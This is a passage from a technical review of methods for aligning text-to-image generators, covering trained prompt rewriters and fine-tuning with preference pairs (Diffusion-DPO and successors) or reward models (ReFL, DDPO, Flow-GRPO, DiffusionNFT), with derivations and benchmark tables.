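A useful rewriter therefore has to supply visual details without an image to copy them from. For "a cherry tree in winter", it has to add details such as bare branches, snow on the ground and low grey light. How well it does this depends heavily on the language model's own knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested six untrained rewriters from the Qwen3.5 family, all of which reasoned before writing, with one fixed generator that accepts structured prompts. Accuracy on GenEval++, a test of prompt fidelity, rose from 46.4% with the smallest rewriter (0.8 billion parameters) to 86.8% with the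 largest (397 billion).

### Training on the generator's images

Most recent rewriters start from a language model far more capable than GPT-2 and train it to reason about the request before rewriting it. According to *SCOPE* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), RePrompt (2025) uses GRPO with rewards for human preference, alignment with the prompt and composition. *PromptEnhancer* (2026) first trains its rewriter to imitate 485,119 examples that people helped select, each containing a user prompt, a chain of reasoning and a rewrite. The second stage uses a reward that checks detailed aspects of the image.

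Jiao and colleagues object that ordinary GRPO treats every token of a rewrite alike. In "three red apples to the left of a blue vase", the words "to the left of" express one decision, but the method adjusts each token separately. Their system trains Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as follows:

1. The rewriter produces seven rewrites and marks the boundaries between phrases. The raw prompt joins them as an eighth member of the group.
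2. The frozen generator draws an image for each, all from the same seed, so that differences in score come from the wording.
3. The scoring models from the benchmarks GenEval and T2I-CompBench check each image against the raw prompt. A small extra reward covers correct formatting.
4. If the raw prompt scored poorly, a rewrite's advantage is its improvement over the raw prompt. Otherwise SCOPE uses the usual GRPO formula.
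5. SCOPE measures how far training has already changed the probability of each phrase and gives all tokens in that phrase a common weight. Before a final rescaling, the weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2.

The last step doesn't identify which phrase improved the picture, since there is still only one score per image. It only makes training treat a phrase as a unit. Even so, it beat ordinary GRPO on all three generators. These are the GenEval scores:

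| Frozen generator | Raw prompt | RePrompt | Ordinary GRPO | SCOPE | Rewriter made for Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The largest change was in placing objects correctly, where FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.16 to 0.84. Its weights had not changed, so the generator must already have been able to place objects correctly when given sufficiently explicit instructions. This is strong evidence for the prompt view, but only for a narrow skill. Training and testing used different prompts but the same scorer, which favours a rewriter that learns what scores well on it. On T2I-CompBench, Qwen-Image's gain was smaller, from 0.628 to 0.667, and ordinary GRPO produced no improvement.

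In *PRISM*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2026) define quality more broadly. They use one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as both rewriter and judge. The model first learns by imitation to rewrite prompts, diagnose faults in images, assign scores and revise prompts based on a diagnosis. In the second stage, it writes eight candidate prompts for each request, and the frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produces an image from each. A frozen copy of the model then scores each image for consistency with the original prompt, attractiveness and likely human preference, with consistency counting for half the score.

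PRISM's reward combines these scores so as to discourage neglecting any one of them. Suppose an image scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.8 for attractiveness and 0.2 for preference, for a weighted average of 0.70. One part of the reward measures the overall distance from three perfect scores, which gives 0.65. The other uses only the largest weighted shortfall, which gives 0.60. The final reward lies between those two numbers, which favours rewrites that raise the weakest score. GSPO, a relative of GRPO that treats the whole rewrite as one unit, then updates the model.

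Tang and colleagues tested the result on 2,000 prompts with scoring models that had played no part in the reward:

| Rewriter | CLIP similarity to raw prompt | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.989 |
| Promptist | 0.283 | 0.281 | 1.019 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.245 | 0.278 | 1.195 |
| PRISM after imitation | 0.280 | 0.297 | 1.201 |
| PRISM after both stages | 0.291 | 0.302 | 1.218 |

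Promptist adds little on a generator two years newer than its own. The untrained model raises ImageReward considerably, but its images match the request less closely. Training then adds little to ImageReward, but imitation restores most of the lost match and accounts for most of the gain on HPSv2. Reinforcement learning improves all three measures slightly and brings similarity above the raw prompt's level. Every column comes from an automatic scorer, so the results would be more convincing with human judges.

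### Feedback that explains the failure

*PEvolve* (2026) points out that a low score may mean the rewrite dropped a requirement, worded it ambiguously or asked for something the generator can't draw. Each problem calls for a different response.

One answer is to check rewrites against the images they produce while preparing the training data. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a rewriter that expanded "a glass of water turned upside down" into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air. Their method, FaithRewriter, generates an image from such a rewrite. A model that can read images then looks for a clear fault, traces it to the wording and writes a corrected prompt. The generator produces an image from that prompt too, and the pair enters the training data only if the new image fixes the fault, keeps everything the raw prompt asked for and introduces no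 new errors.

The rewriter first learns to imitate the corrected prompts. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability it assigns to each corrected prompt relative to the faulty version. Both versions are long and detailed, so the rewriter can't succeed just by writing more. Once trained, it works from text alone, without drawing a trial image.

On FaithRewriter's own test, raw prompts averaged 62.3 across three AI graders and FaithRewriter's rewrites averaged 75.8. A rewriter with the same base model but no image feedback in its training data scored 71.3, and RePrompt, retrained on that base, scored 71.4. The test prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts, but image feedback gave a similar advantage on SpatialGenEval, a public test of complex spatial prompts, where raw prompts scored 63.1, the rewriter without feedback 66.2 and FaithRewriter 70.8. On GenEval,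 where raw prompts already scored 0.87, the two rewriters reached only 0.88 and 0.89. Image feedback therefore seems to matter most for prompts with difficult spatial relations.

Chen and colleagues address the same weakness with a teacher model. They consider an AI judge's scores too unreliable to serve as a reward, so they use them only to discard rewrites whose images fall below a strict standard. For each remaining rewrite, the teacher receives a real image matching the request and predicts each word of the rewrite from the words before it. The rewriter receives only the request and is trained to match those predictions. This gives it guidance on every word, including details missing from the request.

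PEvolve leaves all weights unchanged and improves a library of written instructions for the rewriter, called skills. In each round, the system rewrites and draws each of 40 requests four times. A language model compares the better and worse attempts at the same request, looks for problems that recur across requests, and proposes up to four edits to the library. It then invents 20 new requests to test each edit and revises the edit if the results are poor. The new library replaces the old one only if it scores well enough on 200 separate requests. A single round can therefore use about 1,000 images.

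The final skill library improved on the initial one for infographics, general objects and requests that depend on knowledge. It also helped with several other generators, including some with their built-in rewriter switched on. Anyone can read and correct the skills, a practical advantage of prompt optimisation that is lost when a rewriter is trained.

### Rewriters in released systems

Developers now build rewriters alongside their generators. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Swift-Image, a 6-billion-parameter generator. They use a separate rewriter for knowledge, interpretation and layout so that the generator's limited capacity can go into drawing. The rewriter reasons at length only when a request needs it.

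The Swift-Image rewriter learns from two rewards through GRPO. One checks the rewritten prompt for factual errors, missing requirements and the exact wording of any lettering. The other checks the image that the frozen generator draws from that prompt, which shows whether this particular generator can carry it out. The team standardises each reward within the group before combining them, so they don't have to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

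In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the Boogu team describes an open system with a reasoning rewriter. Both teams used Qwen-Image-Bench, a recent test scored by an AI judge, so their results can show where rewriting helps. The Boogu figures are for Chinese prompts.

| | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment with prompt | Realism | Creativity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift-Image 6B, raw prompt | 51.5 | 53.0 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
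| Swift-Image 6B, rewritten | 53.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 63.3 | 56.3 |
| Boogu base model, raw prompt | 50.4 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 45.4 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| Boogu base model, rewritten | 50.6 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 47.4 | 56.7 | 53.6 |

In both systems, creativity improved most and technical quality least. Better words influence what the picture contains much more than how well the generator renders it. In more than 4,000 blind human votes among nine models, Boogu's fast version also earned a higher rating with the rewriter than without it, and the gain was largest for pictures containing text. The Boogu team attributes this to the rewriter spelling out the exact words to draw.

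The Boogu team calls its rewriter "a translator, not an enhancer". The rewriter should work out that "draw the result of 7 × 8" means drawing 56, and leave an already clear prompt essentially alone. The team argues that under this rule rewriting can never make things worse. But that holds only if the rewriter can tell which prompts are clear. The rule is a design goal, and the rewriter may not always meet it.

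Larger rewriters generally produced larger gains in Boogu's comparison, consistent with Chen and colleagues' results. However, a 122-billion-parameter model did worse than a 27-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model activates only part of its network for each token. Training can also make up for a lack of size. When rewriters could look at a first image before revising the prompt, Tang and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter model beat a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family without that training on all five measures.

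The Boogu team also says that each generator needs its own rewriter, because generators learn from captions in different styles and their developers tune them to different tastes. SCOPE's GenEval results with the rewriter made for Z-Image, another open generator, seem to confirm this. The rewriter lowered Stable Diffusion 3's overall score from 0.63 to 0.42 and its score on single-object prompts from 0.98 to 0.58. But on T2I-CompBench, the same rewriter raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.544 to 0.568 and that of FLUX.1-dev from 0.507 to 0.548. *ConceptMix++* (2025) likewise found that prompts optimised for one model transferred very well to others.

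These findings are compatible if some of what a rewriter learns is general and some is specific to one generator. Stating clearly which object is on the left should help almost any model, while a particular prompt length or format may suit only one. A developer who replaces the generator can probably keep much of what the old rewriter learned, but would be unwise to release the new pair without testing it.

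## The case for changing the generator: fine-tuning on preferred and rejected images

A prompt rewriter compensates for what a generator does badly with a short prompt. Researchers who favour fine-tuning would rather have a generator that handles the short prompt well. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes typical users as people who start with an idea that may be incomplete, write a prompt that may lack details, and hope the picture will match what they like. On this view, the generator's weights should supply what the prompt leaves out, without further work from the user. Some preferences are also hard to put into words. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) mentions poorly drawn hands and faces as a common fault, and few people would think to ask for a hand with five fingers.

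The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on images that people liked and does not use the ones they rejected. Most of the methods below learn from both images in a preference pair, and nearly all of them build on the same derivation.

### How choices become probabilities

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation for language models. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, also used to train reward models, in which people's choices depend only on the difference between two images' scores r. Adding the same amount to both scores therefore changes nothing, and the derivation uses this property. The model also assumes a single score for everyone, so it treats differences in taste as noise.

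Suppose the scores were known. The aim would be to raise the average score while a KL penalty of strength β keeps the generator close to the original. This problem has an exact solution:

p_new(image) = p_old(image) · exp( r(image) / β ) / Z

The formula multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a generator can draw only two pictures for "a cherry tree in winter": blossom, with probability 80% and a score of 0, and bare branches, with probability 20% and a score of 2. With β = 1, the bare tree's probability grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, before rescaling. The new probabilities are 35% for blossom and 65% for bare branches. With a stronger penalty, β = 2, the bare tree reaches only 40%.

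In this idealised solution, a picture that the original generator had zero probability of drawing would stay at zero, however high its score. Fine-tuning would therefore make good pictures more common but wouldn't add any that the generator couldn't already draw. The case for better prompts also depends on abilities the generator already has.

In practice the scores are unknown, and nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible image. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the score instead:

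r(image) = β · log( p_new(image) / p_old(image) ) + β · log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the image, so it is the same for both halves of a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(preferred over rejected) = σ( β · log[ p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred) ] − β · log[ p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected) ] )

In the cherry tree example with β = 1, the two logarithms are 1.18 and −0.82. They differ by 2, the same as the difference in scores. Training can therefore use the change in the generator's probabilities as the score, and adjust the generator's weights until this formula fits people's recorded choices, without a separate reward model.

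### How probabilities become denoising errors

A language model can calculate the probability of a text, but a diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of an image, because countless denoising paths can lead to the same one. Diffusion-DPO, introduced by Bram Wallace and colleagues in late 2023, avoids this problem. It assigns the reward to the whole path, approximates the path by adding noise to the finished image, and makes the comparison at one noise level at a time. The logarithms then become differences in how accurately the generator predicts the added noise. Roughly, the better a generator is at removing noise from an image, the more likely it is to produce that image.

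Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, write out the resulting loss, the quantity that training reduces. With one prompt for both images, it simplifies to:

loss = −log σ( k · [ gain(preferred) − gain(rejected) ] )

An image's gain is the original model's squared error on it minus the trained model's. The number k combines β with factors that depend on the noise level.

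One update works as follows. The training program takes a preference pair, picks a noise level and adds noise to both images. The generator and a frozen copy of the original each predict the noise, and the program adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the loss. In this invented example, k is 500 and the original model's errors are 0.120 on the preferred image and 0.100 on the rejected one:

| | Before the update | After the update |
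|---|---|---|
| Error on the preferred image | 0.121 | 0.119 |
| Error on the rejected image | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| Gain on the preferred image | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Gain on the rejected image | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| k × difference in gains | −1 | +1 |
| Probability given to the person's actual choice | 27% | 73% |
| Loss | 1.31 | 0.31 |

A real update would change the errors much less. The strength of each adjustment is proportional to the probability the generator assigns to the wrong choice, here 73% before the update and 27% after. Pairs that the generator already ranks correctly therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a language model to degenerate.

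The loss has a serious weakness because it depends only on the difference in gains. If the errors rose to 0.130 and 0.120, the generator would have become worse at both images, yet the formula would give the person's choice a probability of 99%. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows this in practice. During training, the error on preferred images kept rising while the margin over rejected ones grew, and the pictures became oversaturated or distorted. Adding a safeguard to Diffusion-DPO and two similar methods raised their preference scores without making the images less attractive.

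### Pick-a-Pic and the first results

Pick-a-Pic provided the large supply of image pairs that Diffusion-DPO needed. Kirstain and colleagues built a free web app in which users wrote a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and this repeated until the user changed the prompt. The team recruited users through social media rather than paying crowd workers, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they had in mind. Friends and colleagues who tried to guess the users' choices scored 68%, compared with 57% for random guessing.

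The second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts once ties are left out. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL. Wallace and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, later tested the released models on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. These are the ImageReward scores:

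| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.074 | 0.744 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.642 | 0.647 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.250 | 0.934 |

Many of the preferred images came from models better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them easily improved it. SDXL was already about as good as its training images, and imitation made it worse. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports the same pattern. Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL using the same pairs of preferred and rejected images, which is good evidence that the comparison itself provides useful information.

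There is less evidence about how much people notice the improvement. Xu and colleagues ran a blind study in which 16 participants compared images for 300 prompts. Their own method beat the original SDXL in 66.0% of comparisons and Diffusion-DPO in 63.3%. Diffusion-DPO should have been much harder to beat than SDXL if it were a large improvement. It raised the average GenEval score from 0.578 to 0.592, but lowered the score for placing objects correctly from 0.128 to 0.108.

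### Learning without pairs

Pairs are expensive to collect, while websites already have huge numbers of likes and dislikes. Li and colleagues designed Diffusion-KTO to learn from such ratings of single images. It compares each image's implied reward, the same logarithm as before, with a reference level. Training pushes the rewards of liked images above that level and those of disliked images below it. The adjustments shrink as an image's reward moves far from the reference level in either direction, a pattern borrowed from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses.

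They tested it by splitting the Pick-a-Pic pairs into single images. An image counted as liked if anyone had preferred it at least once, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. In 300 human judgements, the fine-tuned model beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons and Diffusion-DPO in 69%. This shows that training can work without pairs, but the labels still came from side-by-side choices. Likes from a real website could be much less informative. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) points out another risk. If the disliked images happen to include many cats, the generator may learn to avoid cats.

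Wu and colleagues also object to pairs, because a choice between two excellent images teaches little and a choice between two bad ones never shows the model what a good picture looks like. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, uses only a small set of top-ranked images as good examples and contrasts them with images the generator produces during training. The generator learns to denoise the good examples better and to move away from its own current output. The loss stops rewarding further separation once the gap is large enough.

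Diffusion-DRO, trained on only 500 good examples, beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of human comparisons. It also beat Diffusion-KTO in 67% of comparisons and Diffusion-DPO in 57%, using versions of both that had first trained on the same 500 images. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is the fairest test against learning from pairs, and the lead there is modest. Wu and colleagues chose the 500 images using the reward model HPSv2, so the method relies on a reward model more than its description suggests.

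### Changing the text instead of the images

In Diffusion-DPO, both images in a pair share the user's prompt, even when the rejected one doesn't match it. Saeidi and colleagues argue that this makes the rejected image harder to learn from. They used CLIP to measure how well Pick-a-Pic images match their prompts, and the average scores for preferred and rejected images were only 1.3 points apart. They instead give each image its own caption, written by a vision-language model. In the best version, a language model also slightly distorts the rejected image's caption.

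Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 20,000 pairs raised its GenEval score from 0.478 to 0.510, compared with 0.486 for Diffusion-DPO. Some of this advantage came from better captions, since Diffusion-DPO reached 0.496 when it used the preferred image's new caption for both images. Most of the improvement was in counting, where the score rose from 0.35 to 0.54. Placement again got worse, falling from 0.09 to 0.05.

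*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the second image. A language model edits the correct caption of a good image so that it no longer fits, for example by changing "three trees" to "five trees". The generator then learns to denoise the image better with the correct caption than with the wrong one. The loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO, except that each pair consists of two captions. People don't have to compare images, and a developer can make as many pairs as needed.

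On PartiPrompts, ImageReward scored the resulting images higher than those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 79% of prompts. Much of that came from an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on a million captioned images, which reached 74% on its own. Diffusion-DPO reached 65%, but in this test it used artificial pairs, whose rejected images were generated from the edited captions. The team also had to cap the part of the loss that pushes away wrong captions because without the cap, image quality declined after several steps, a problem similar to the one described in *Diffusion-SDPO*.

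Edited captions can teach a generator what "five trees" means, but they don't show which of two accurate pictures people would prefer. A second test suggests that this information matters. Cheng Xian and colleagues trained on the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic and compared their results with published results for methods that use the human labels. Their version of Diffusion-KTO did better than the original on CLIP similarity, but HPSv2 scored its images above those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 71% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 84% for the original. Human labels still seem valuable for teaching a generator what people prefer, even if it can learn to follow prompts without them.

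### Credit for particular words

A preference label applies to a whole image, although the reason for the choice may be very local. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One picture may win only because the number is legible, while the two also differ in background, pose and lighting. Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit evenly over all of these. ToPO distributes it as follows:

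1. A frozen copy of the original model receives both images with the same noise, at four noise levels.
2. ToPO measures how much the model's errors on the two images differ at each position and noise level. Large differences show where and when the images diverge in ways that matter to the model.
3. The model's attention maps link each word of the prompt to regions of the preferred image. Words such as "42" receive more weight if their regions contain large differences.
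4. Those weights carry over to the corresponding regions, so a background that the prompt never mentions counts for less in the loss.

The human label still determines which image the generator should move towards. ToPO needs no extra annotation and took only 500 updates to train. On SDXL, it raised the GenEval average to 0.617 and the placement score to 0.168. The placement score is a real improvement on Diffusion-DPO's but is still very low.

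On Stable Diffusion 1.5, word-level credit explains only a small part of ToPO's lead over the released Diffusion-DPO model in ImageReward. ToPO scored 0.812 and Diffusion-DPO 0.250, but ToPO started from a model already fine-tuned on preferred images, which scored 0.642. With the same weight everywhere, ToPO scored 0.769. Uneven weights helped more on GenEval, raising the average from 0.471 to 0.509. However, randomly shuffled weights reached 0.493, so only part of that gain came from assigning credit to the right places. Each control was a single training run.

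### Do old pairs still help?

Pick-a-Pic's pairs show which images some people preferred in 2023, from the generators available then. *Linear-DPO* (2026) warns that these images have low resolution and limited quality, so training on them may make poor use of a more capable model. Cheng Xian and colleagues likewise argue that a developer who changes the base model may need to collect preferences again. Rafailov and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, since their derivation works best when the pairs come from the model being trained. When the pairs come from elsewhere, their paper recommends first fine-tuning on the preferred examples. This extra step helps Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the SDXL results suggest that it can harm a generator that is already as good as the data.

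The preferences in the data may be unrepresentative as well as old. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls Pick-a-Pic's origin in a public app both its main strength and its main caveat. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some users chose carelessly and that sexual content remained despite their filters. Li and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic's images but took the prompts for their human study from another dataset because some of Pick-a-Pic's prompts were inappropriate.

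One reply is that Diffusion-DPO trains a model on the difference between the old images in each pair, rather than training it to copy them. A choice between two mediocre pictures can therefore still teach a better model that people prefer well-formed hands. The improvement in SDXL supports this, but SDXL dates from the same period as the images. The argument is harder to apply to a recent generator that seldom makes the mistakes that distinguished rejected images from preferred ones in 2023.

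Another response is to collect newer data. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, *Linear-DPO* uses part of HPDv3, a later collection that includes images from that model and FLUX.1-dev. *ImageGem* (2025) records what 57,000 people did with 242,000 customised models between September 2023 and January 2025. Because it keeps each person's preferences separate, it could support training for individual tastes instead of the single shared score that Bradley-Terry assumes. But any fixed dataset will also become outdated. Diffusion-DRO partly avoids this by using the generator's current output for contrast, and reinforcement learning goes further by scoring fresh images throughout training.

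Researchers were still training on Pick-a-Pic in September 2026, mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. This makes new methods easy to compare with old ones, but it leaves little evidence about how training on the same pairs would affect a current generator such as Qwen-Image-2.0.

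## The case for changing the generator: fine-tuning against a reward model

Training against a reward model avoids outdated preference pairs by using new images from the current generator. The reward model scores these images, and training adjusts the generator's weights so that the next images score higher. Each update therefore targets mistakes the generator still makes. But the human judgements behind the scores can be old. The reward model PickScore, for example, was trained on the same Pick-a-Pic choices as Diffusion-DPO.

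A score alone isn't enough to determine which of the generator's weights to change. In 2023, some researchers directly calculated how each weight affected the score, while others treated the score as feedback on a series of random choices.

### Sending the score back through the image

Reward backpropagation trains the generator directly on the reward model's score. The generator, the decoder and the reward model are all neural networks, so together they form one calculation from the generator's weights to a score. Backpropagation works backwards through this calculation to find the gradient, which is how much the score would respond to a small change in each weight. Training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the score.

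Jiazheng Xu and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, ReFL, in 2023 alongside the reward model ImageReward. One update works as follows:

1. The generator denoises as usual, but stops at a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40.
2. From there it predicts the finished image in a single jump. In the notation for flow matching, the jump is x₀ = x(t) − t · v.
3. The decoder turns this prediction into pixels, and the reward model scores them.
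4. The gradient passes from the score back through the reward model, the decoder and that one denoising step into the weights.

The formula shows why ReFL applies the reward model only at late steps. An error in the velocity v shifts the predicted image by t times that error, so predictions from early steps are too blurry for a reward model to score reliably. If the velocity should be −3 but is predicted as −2.8, the image prediction is off by 0.15 at an early step (t = 0.75) but by only 0.02 at a late one (t = 0.1).

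Memory is another reason to use only a few steps, since the computer has to store the intermediate results of every step the gradient passes through. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that even a single step involves the generator, decoder and reward model in one memory-heavy calculation. DRaFT and AlignProp, also from 2023, run the sampler to the end and then send the gradient back through part of the process. DRaFT's less demanding version uses only the last K steps (K can be as low as one), while AlignProp varies the number of steps at random. Both reported higher rewards than the reinforcement learning methods of the time.

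The picture's layout has largely settled by the last few steps. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so training on late steps can still change early ones, but the gradient doesn't measure that effect. The method is therefore better suited to improving texture and finish than to getting the number of objects right.

The reward must also be differentiable, meaning that a slight change to the pixels produces a slight change in the score. ImageReward meets this condition, but a rule that counts apples does not, because the count stays at three until a fourth apple appears, so the gradient is zero until then. A program that reads lettering has the same problem.

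### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it can use rewards like these. DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator takes the prompt, the noise level and the current latent, and its decision is the next latent. The generator receives a reward only after the last step.

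The diffusion samplers that DDPO used add some fresh noise at every step, so the next latent comes from a bell-shaped distribution around the generator's prediction. The training program can calculate how probable the chosen latent was, and how a change in the weights would alter that probability. The update, called a policy gradient, is

change in θ ∝ average over images of [ A · sum over steps of ∇ log p(next latent, given current latent and prompt) ]

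where A is the amount by which the image's score exceeds the expected score, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. If an image scores well, every random move that led to it becomes more probable. No gradient passes through the reward. Black and colleagues could therefore train Stable Diffusion to make images that compressed into unusually small files, as well as images that a vision-language model judged closer to their prompts. DDPO did better than reward-weighted training, which simply gives high-scoring images more influence in ordinary training.

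In DPOK, published the same year, Ying Fan and colleagues added a KL penalty to the policy gradient and used ImageReward as the reward. They reported better prompt fidelity and image quality than with supervised fine-tuning. Many later methods keep a version of the KL penalty.

The drawback of a policy gradient is that it learns from only one number per image. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the GRPO version assigns the same advantage to every denoising step of an image. A good image can include some harmful steps, so training has to average over many images to tell which steps helped.

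### Flow-GRPO

Flow-matching generators lack the random steps that DDPO relies on, so Flow-GRPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, adds fresh noise during training. To keep the latent from becoming noisier than the generator expects, the sampler first removes a little more of the old noise than usual:

x(next) = x − d · [ v + (s² / 2t) · ( x + (1 − t) · v ) ] + s · √d · z

Here d is the step length, s sets the strength of the fresh noise, and z is a new random number. The term x + (1 − t) · v is the generator's estimate of the noise already in the latent.

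The latent number from the earlier example starts as noise at −1 and should end at 2. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, it is 0.5, the velocity is −3 and the estimated noise is −1. An ordinary step of length 0.1 moves it to 0.80. Flow-GRPO, which uses s = 0.7 at this point, instead moves it to 0.85 and then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. The old noise now has a strength of 0.35 and the new noise 0.22. Because the two are independent, the squares of their strengths add, giving a combined strength of about 0.41. This is close to the 0.40 appropriate for t = 0.4, and smaller steps would bring it closer.

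The step now has a probability. If the random draw takes the number to 1.07 and the finished image scores above its group's average, GRPO adjusts the weights so that the centre of the distribution moves from 0.85 towards 1.07. If the image scores below average, the centre moves away from 1.07. In Liu and colleagues' tests, very weak noise made learning slow and very strong noise ruined the images. Generating the training images in 10 steps rather than 40 made training more than four times as fast.

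They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three rewards, drawing 24 images for each prompt and training a LoRA:

- The composition reward uses GenEval's object detector. An image gets part of the credit for the right number of objects and the rest if their colours or positions are also right.
- The text reward is 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering, divided by the length of the requested text. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75.
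- The preference reward is PickScore.

The next table shows the results, including two scores on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. ImageReward estimates human preference, and DeQA rates technical image quality.

| Training | Score on its own task | ImageReward | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Composition 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 0.87 | 4.07 |
| Composition, with KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 4.01 |
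| Composition, without | 0.95 | 0.44 | 2.77 |
| Text, with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 |
| Text, without | 0.93 | 0.58 | 3.66 |
| Preference, with KL penalty | 23.31 | 1.28 | 4.22 |
| Preference, without | 23.41 | 1.24 | 4.16 |

Counting accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.95, and accuracy in placing objects rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The overall GenEval score passed GPT-4o's 0.84. With the KL penalty, the composition and text runs improved with almost no loss of general image quality. Without it, they scored as well on their own task, but other pictures became clearly worse.

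The improvements also extended beyond the training prompts. After training on 60 kinds of object, the generator scored 0.90 on prompts about 20 other kinds, up from 0.64. It was trained to draw two to four objects, but its accuracy with five or six also rose, from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses very different objects and relations, its score for object positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, though its texture score fell slightly.

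Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the best image in each group, reward-weighted training and a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that paired the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO beat them all. DPO came second when it used new images generated during training, and did less well when every image came from the original model. These results support the argument for fresh images and suggest that reinforcement learning has a further benefit.

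### Cheaper ways to use a reward

DanceGRPO appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO and makes the sampler random in a similar way. Both methods save and process whole denoising paths, which takes a lot of memory and compute. DiffusionNFT, introduced later in 2025, needs only the finished images.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, set out how it works. The generator draws a group of images with any ordinary sampler. Each image's advantage becomes a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. The program then adds noise to the image, as in flow-matching training, and compares the generator's predicted velocity with the correct one, u. In the simplest setting, the loss is

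loss = r · (v − u)² + (1 − r) · (2·v_old − v − u)²

where v_old is the prediction of the model that drew the image and v is the new prediction. The second term contains the mirror image of v on the other side of v_old, so reducing that error pushes v away from u. For a single image, the loss is lowest at

v = v_old + (2r − 1) · (u − v_old)

If the old prediction is −2.5 and the correct velocity is −3, a good image with r = 0.8 moves the ideal prediction to −2.8, an average image leaves it at −2.5, and a bad image with r = 0.2 moves it to −2.2. Much as in Diffusion-DPO, the generator learns to reproduce good images more accurately and bad ones less accurately, but it learns from a group of its current images instead of an old pair. As with any such method, the result depends on the reward. Su and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train generators against several reward models. Their own reward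 model, which was better at judging composition and position, led to GenEval scores 5.5% higher on average.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* describes a method from August 2026, DiffusionOPSD, that brings the reward's gradient back but keeps it out of the generator's training step:

1. A slowly updated copy of the generator draws images. The program saves a latent from late in each run, along with the copy's prediction of the finished image.
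2. The reward model's gradient shows how to change that prediction to raise or lower the score. A few small steps in each direction produce a better target and a worse one, both close to the original.
3. The generator learns to predict something nearer the better target and further from the worse one. Neither the decoder nor the reward model takes part in this step, so it needs much less memory.
4. The slow copy moves a little towards the newly trained generator, and the process repeats.

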